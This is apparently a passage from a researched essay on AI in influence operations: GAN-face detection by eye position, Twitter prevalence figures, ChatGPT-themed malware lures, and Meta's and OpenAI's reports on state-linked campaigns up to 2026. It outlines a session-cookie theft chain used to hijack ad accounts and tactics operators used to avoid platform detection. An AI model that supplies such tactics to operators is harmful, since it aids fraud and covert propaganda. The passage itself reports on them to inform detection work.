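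The Ramsey case also shows that a GAN face can have a traceable original when an operator buys it from a catalogue. Goldstein and DiResta found the identical face, with a different background, on a website that sells generated portraits and lets customers choose age, sex and ethnicity.

For Twitter, researchers have estimated how common the faces were among ordinary accounts. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, turned the eye test into a number. Their software locates the center of each eye as a fraction of the picture's width and height, then calculates:

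(left eye's distance from the usual GAN position + right eye's distance from the usual GAN position) ÷ 2√2

A result of 0 is a perfect match. Yang and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.02, which lets the eyes be off by about 11 pixels on average in a 400-by-400-pixel picture. That cutoff caught 99.4% of the pictures from 1,420 accounts they already believed had GAN faces.

The researchers then ran the eye test on 254,275 active accounts, sampled on June 1, 2023, and got 1,181 matches. Two of them inspected the matches and agreed that 54 were highly likely to be GAN faces and that 113 were at least likely, which gives a range of 0.021% to 0.044% of active accounts. At least one of the two rejected each of the other 1,068, so by their judgment about 90% of the test's matches were false. Many real people also have centered portraits, and GAN faces are rare enough that these chance matches outnumber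 them.

Yang and colleagues treat their range as a lower bound because the software can miss stretched or tilted pictures. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) used a different method and found a similar figure of 0.052%, or 7,723 of almost 15 million profile pictures.

These tiny percentages are consistent with Meta's two-thirds figure. The Twitter studies counted individual accounts among users in general, while Meta counted networks it had already identified as deceptive. AI-generated faces can be very rare on a platform and still appear at least once in most fake networks.

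Twitter's record of removing these accounts is less reassuring than Meta's, as Nimmo describes it. When Yang and colleagues checked the 1,420 accounts in December 2023, all 1,066 in the largest group appeared to be suspended, but only 14.9% of the others did. Many of these accounts also sent scams or spam, so a recognizable fake face and suspicious behavior together were often not enough to get an account removed.

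### Newer image generators

The eye test has lost much of its value since then. Most newer image generators use diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a written description. A user can ask for a person's whole upper body in front of the Eiffel Tower, so the eyes can be anywhere in the frame. DFRLab reported in 2025 that diffusion images had overtaken GAN images and that many techniques for spotting GAN faces no longer worked on the latest models. Yang and colleagues had already warned that their method might not work on diffusion models.

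*NAMESAKES* (2026), which tests whether image generators have memorized real people's identities, offers indirect evidence that eye positions vary in generated faces. It used software to move every generated face into a standard position before comparing faces, a step that would be largely unnecessary if the generators always put the eyes in the same place. However, it treated real photos the same way. Matching eye positions are still a useful clue to an unedited GAN face, but their absence is now very weak evidence that a face is real.

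DFRLab lists new clues for identifying AI-generated pictures: overly smooth skin, studio lighting, malformed fingers and misspelled words, including "Trump". Some fake accounts in Moldova used pictures that still had the watermark of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in the corner. Some of these errors are already becoming less common as models improve.

Comparing accounts may stay useful for longer, especially if operators keep choosing volume over quality. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* describes campaigns that use AI tools to create personas and that produce low-quality material at scale. In a campaign that Meta and OpenAI attributed to the Israeli marketing firm STOIC, more than 100 accounts on X had faces made with diffusion models, and DFRLab noticed slight variations of the same men on different accounts. It suspected that the operators had used Midjourney. Because Midjourney makes four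 images at a time, an investigator who finds three such lookalikes has reason to search for a fourth.

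## ChatGPT-themed malware and the 2023 assessment of generative AI

In May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT was released, Meta announced that criminals were exploiting the chatbot's popularity to spread malware. Since March, the company's analysts had found around ten malware families (groups of related malicious programs) that posed as ChatGPT or similar tools. Meta had blocked more than 1,000 links to them.

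Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, presented this finding in *Meta's Q1 2023 Security Reports* (2023). According to CyberScoop's *When it comes to online scams, 'ChatGPT is the new crypto'*, the Meta researchers Duc H. Nguyen and Ryan Victory wrote a more technical blog post. Nimmo was not among those who published the finding. The report that he and Gleicher introduced the same day covered three espionage groups and six influence operations.

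### From lure to hijacked ad account

The criminals were after businesses that advertise online. As Meta and CyberScoop described it, the scheme went roughly like this:

1. The criminals promoted a supposed ChatGPT tool on social media or through sponsored search results.
2. The victim installed it, for instance as a browser extension from an official web store. Some of these extensions really did include working ChatGPT features, probably to avoid suspicion.
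3. The malware stole logins from the victim's browser. The most useful were session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in, because a thief who has one may not need a password or a two-factor code.
4. From the victim's personal account, the criminals reached the business accounts that the victim helped manage.
5. They ran their own ads on those accounts.

Meta described the theft in most detail for NodeStealer, a separate malware family that posed as PDF and spreadsheet files and didn't use ChatGPT as a lure. NodeStealer searched the browser for a Facebook session cookie and stopped if it found none. If it found one, it also took saved passwords for Facebook, Gmail and Outlook. It then used the victim's own computer to look up their advertising accounts, so the requests looked like ordinary use. Meta discovered NodeStealer within two weeks of its release and saw no new samples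 after February 27.

Ducktail, an older malware family from Vietnam, was harder to stop. Meta had been cutting off the sessions that Ducktail's operators stole. Probably in response, the operators automated the next step so that they could gain administrator rights over a business before Meta reacted.

The attackers used ChatGPT's name as bait. Gleicher told reporters that Meta hadn't yet seen attackers use generative AI to craft the attacks or to interact with victims, but he added that it was very early. Rosen compared the lures to earlier scams that exploited interest in cryptocurrency. After Meta blocked their links, many of the operators switched to other popular themes, such as Google's Bard chatbot and marketing help for TikTok, which supports the comparison. The number of blocked links is a measure of how active the operators were, not of how many people installed the malware.

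Criminals were still using AI tools as bait two years later. In *Text-to-Malware* (2025), Google's security firm Mandiant described a group with ties to Vietnam that bought thousands of ads, mostly on Facebook, for imitation AI video generators. Visitors who requested a video instead received malware that stole their logins, cookies and Facebook data. Mandiant found that a sample of more than 120 of the ads had reached over 2.3 million people in the European Union, though most of them presumably never clicked.

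### What Meta had seen by November 2023

The November 2023 report covered influence operators who used AI to make content. The byline listed Nimmo first, followed by Gleicher, Franklin, Lindsay Hundley and Mike Torrey. Meta sorted the examples by medium.

The main example for images was the GAN profile faces. There were two examples for video. In early 2022, Meta had removed a deepfake in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to make a statement he never made. It had first appeared on a reportedly hacked website, and Meta knew of no influence operation on its apps that was behind it. The second example was from Spamouflage, whose operators had posted videos with AI-generated newsreaders. Spamouflage was also the source of the only audio example from a covert operation. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had found a doctored YouTube video, aimed at Canadians,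 with a voice that was probably AI-generated. Hardly any real users engaged with it.

The inventory has no entry for text, although ChatGPT had just made text much easier to produce. Operators may have used generated text without being detected, because a competent paragraph gives an investigator much less to go on than a fake face or voice, which often has visible or audible flaws. Naushad UzZaman, a co-founder of Blackbird.AI, said in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* that there was no reliable way to detect generated text. Six months after Meta's report, OpenAI published its first report on influence operations, based on its own users' activity. Michigan Public (2024) reported that operators in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used OpenAI's tools to write comments in several languages and invent biographies for fake accounts. So Meta's finding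 that operators' use of AI was "limited and not very effective" covered mainly the kinds of AI content that its staff could recognize.

Based on this record, Meta forecast that AI-generated content in general, like the GAN faces before it, was unlikely to help operators hide, because operators leave behavioral traces before they post anything. It also forecast that AI was unlikely to solve the main problem of sophisticated operators, who could already produce content but struggled to find real people to read it. Meta hedged both forecasts and wrote that its assessment would continue to evolve.

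### Does AI help operations stay hidden?

Other researchers had expected worse. In January 2023, Josh Goldstein and colleagues from Georgetown, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They expected language models to attract new operators by making propaganda cheaper, and to make it more persuasive, especially when propagandists wrote the target language badly. They also thought propaganda would become harder to discover. Investigators often find a network because its accounts paste the same text, as Spamouflage's did, and a language model can word every comment differently.

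Several later cases support Meta's first forecast. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns from China that used ChatGPT to write comments and make images for X. OpenAI examined accounts that had all quoted the same post. The accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X had apparently suspended all of them without OpenAI's help, even though their wording was original.

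AI use can also expose an operation that might otherwise have stayed hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts led to a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. Most of the articles on its website were real academic work copied from other sites. OpenAI found the original source for 34 of the 36 articles it sampled.

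But Meta's forecast covered AI only as a way to make content, and operators now use it for other work too. One of the Chinese groups asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Its members also used ChatGPT to polish internal reports on how to avoid detection on Facebook, for instance by keeping backup accounts and running accounts separately. If AI helps operators plan how their accounts behave, it affects the signals that Meta relied on. There is no sign that AI helped this group much, but Meta's 2023 reasoning doesn't rule out that it could.

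Some operations also leave few of those signals. A social media platform has little chance of noticing an email to an editor, for example. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned Iranian users who had invented seven journalists and pitched articles to editors under their names. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the articles OpenAI found appeared over more than a year, from July 2025 to October 2026.

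A more basic problem with judging AI from operations that investigators have caught is that the ones they miss may be less clumsy. Suppose 20 operations use AI and investigators catch the eight clumsiest. Anyone who studies only those eight will conclude that AI doesn't help operators hide, even if it is helping the other 12 do so. Meta's evidence had this weakness, and so does OpenAI's. Nimmo acknowledged this when he presented OpenAI's first report in May 2024, saying "What you have is what we've got so far," according to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024).

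OpenAI cannot see or recognize some of the ways operators use AI. Operators can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers, where no AI company sees the prompts. OpenAI has reported that one Chinese strategy for covert operations emphasizes using Chinese models this way. Operators also spread their work across several companies' tools. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian group that made videos with other companies' AI tools. Even when OpenAI can see a prompt, it may not be able to tell what the prompt is for. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) gives translating a text and building a website as examples of requests that could be either innocent or part of an operation.

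The first forecast has held up fairly well for the networks of fake social media accounts that investigators know about. No one knows whether it also holds for networks they haven't found, and more reports of the same kind can't settle that question.

### Does AI help operations find an audience?

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing the same propaganda site before and after its operators adopted AI. The site, DCWeekly, had links to a Russian influence campaign. Its operators began using OpenAI's models in September 2023, and the site then published more articles on a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

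This supports Goldstein and colleagues on cost but not on persuasion, because the operators produced more propaganda of about the same quality. It doesn't contradict Meta's second forecast, because the people in the survey were given the articles to read, and Meta thought the hard part was getting anyone to read them.

OpenAI uses Nimmo's Breakout Scale to rate most of the operations it exposes. It rated every case low in its first report, and for more than two years few cases rose above Category Two. The 2026 ratings are more varied. The October ratings come from *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

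| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign on technology and tariffs, June 2026 | Short comments and cartoons | Category One |
| Russian fake think tank in Israel, August 2026 | Posts promoting its website | Low end of Category Three |
| Iranian comments, October 2026 | Batches of social media comments | Category Two |
| Iranian articles, October 2026 | Polishing articles and writing pitches to editors | Category Four |
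| Russian operation in Latin America, October 2026 | Internal reports to superiors | Category Five |

The two Iranian rows are the most informative because the same people used the same AI for both. Their comments drew few likes, views or replies, but roughly a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or syndicated almost 100 of their articles. OpenAI also found that, across the campaigns it investigated for the October report, stories that operators placed in established media seemed to reach more people than those they pushed through fake accounts.

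The gap may be smaller than the ratings suggest. The Breakout Scale doesn't measure readership, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew little reaction. Not every article had to get past an editor, either. One of the fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication.

Still, AI probably helped the Iranians. Darren Linvill, who worked on the DCWeekly study, told NPR that it gave them language that read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also reports that they used AI to write the pitches. Making content and winning an audience, which Meta's second forecast treated as separate problems,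 are closely connected for someone pitching to an editor, because a well-written article can reach the outlet's existing audience.

An earlier hint of this appeared in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2025), published that February. The report described a user in China who had ChatGPT write comments attacking a dissident and long Spanish-language articles attacking the United States. The comments attracted little engagement, but mainstream news outlets in Latin America published the articles.

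Meta had anticipated part of the danger, warning in the same November 2023 report that generative AI could help operators reach people whose language and culture they didn't know. The forecast was also explicitly about sophisticated operators, but the Iranian operation looked to OpenAI like the work of a commercial firm for hire, which may have had more to gain from a writing assistant than a well-staffed state agency would.

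The Russian operation got the highest rating, but AI contributed less to its success. Its operators appear to have controlled a supposed research center in Latin America through an invented director called "Mia Clark". The center's local employees wrote most of its material and apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five because a politician had responded to one of its stories. The operators claimed that they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. The operators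 could have done this without AI, since it required only a fake email address and a good sense of what would anger Poles.

The operation did use AI for some of its other fakes. In 2023, Meta had warned that operators might use generative AI to forge supposedly hacked material, but it hadn't yet seen a covert operation do so. By 2026 the Russians were using ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one recording they circulated during protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

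These cases are evidence against the second forecast if it meant that AI would make no difference to reach. They are consistent with a weaker reading, because AI didn't make fake accounts popular, and the operations with the widest reach relied on old methods such as front organizations, forged letters and invented journalists. OpenAI concluded that these operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier.

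### What Nimmo took with him to OpenAI

Nimmo has been a public voice for OpenAI's reports since the first one. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes him presenting the June 2025 report to journalists, and he discussed the June 2026 report with his colleague Albert Zhang at an OpenAI event. He is a named author of some reports, including the October 2024 update, written with Michael Flossman. The June and August 2026 reports name no individual authors, and NPR, CyberScoop and The Record covered the October 2026 cases without quoting him, so those reports should not be treated as his own words.

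His methods are still easy to recognize in them. OpenAI has adopted both the Breakout Scale and the principle of judging behavior rather than opinion. The principle mattered in June 2026, when one of the Chinese campaigns blamed data centers for rising electricity prices. Many Americans sincerely hold that view, and Nimmo and Zhang stressed that OpenAI was investigating deception and hidden coordination, not trying to suppress the debate.

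Meta's distrust of operators' boasts also carried over to OpenAI. In November 2023, Meta warned of "perception hacking", in which operators try to gain influence by convincing people that they are everywhere. In October 2026, OpenAI warned that the Russian operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their internal reports were poor evidence of impact.

At Meta, Nimmo's team could see accounts, followers and ad payments, whereas investigators at OpenAI see what operators type. In the Russian case, this included discussions of wages and of whom to hire and fire. Such material reveals much more about how an operation works, but OpenAI has to search other companies' platforms and the news to find out whether anyone noticed the operation.

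OpenAI also has a stake in the subject. It sells the tools that operators misuse, and its June 2026 report exposed campaigns against OpenAI itself and against data centers, which it needs. *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, from the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, criticized NPR's story on the June 2025 report for relying only on Nimmo and OpenAI's own reports, and so letting the company cast itself as the good guy.

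Outsiders could check more of the October 2026 cases, because much of the evidence was in published articles. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake journalists on the website of Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that has since taken down their author pages.
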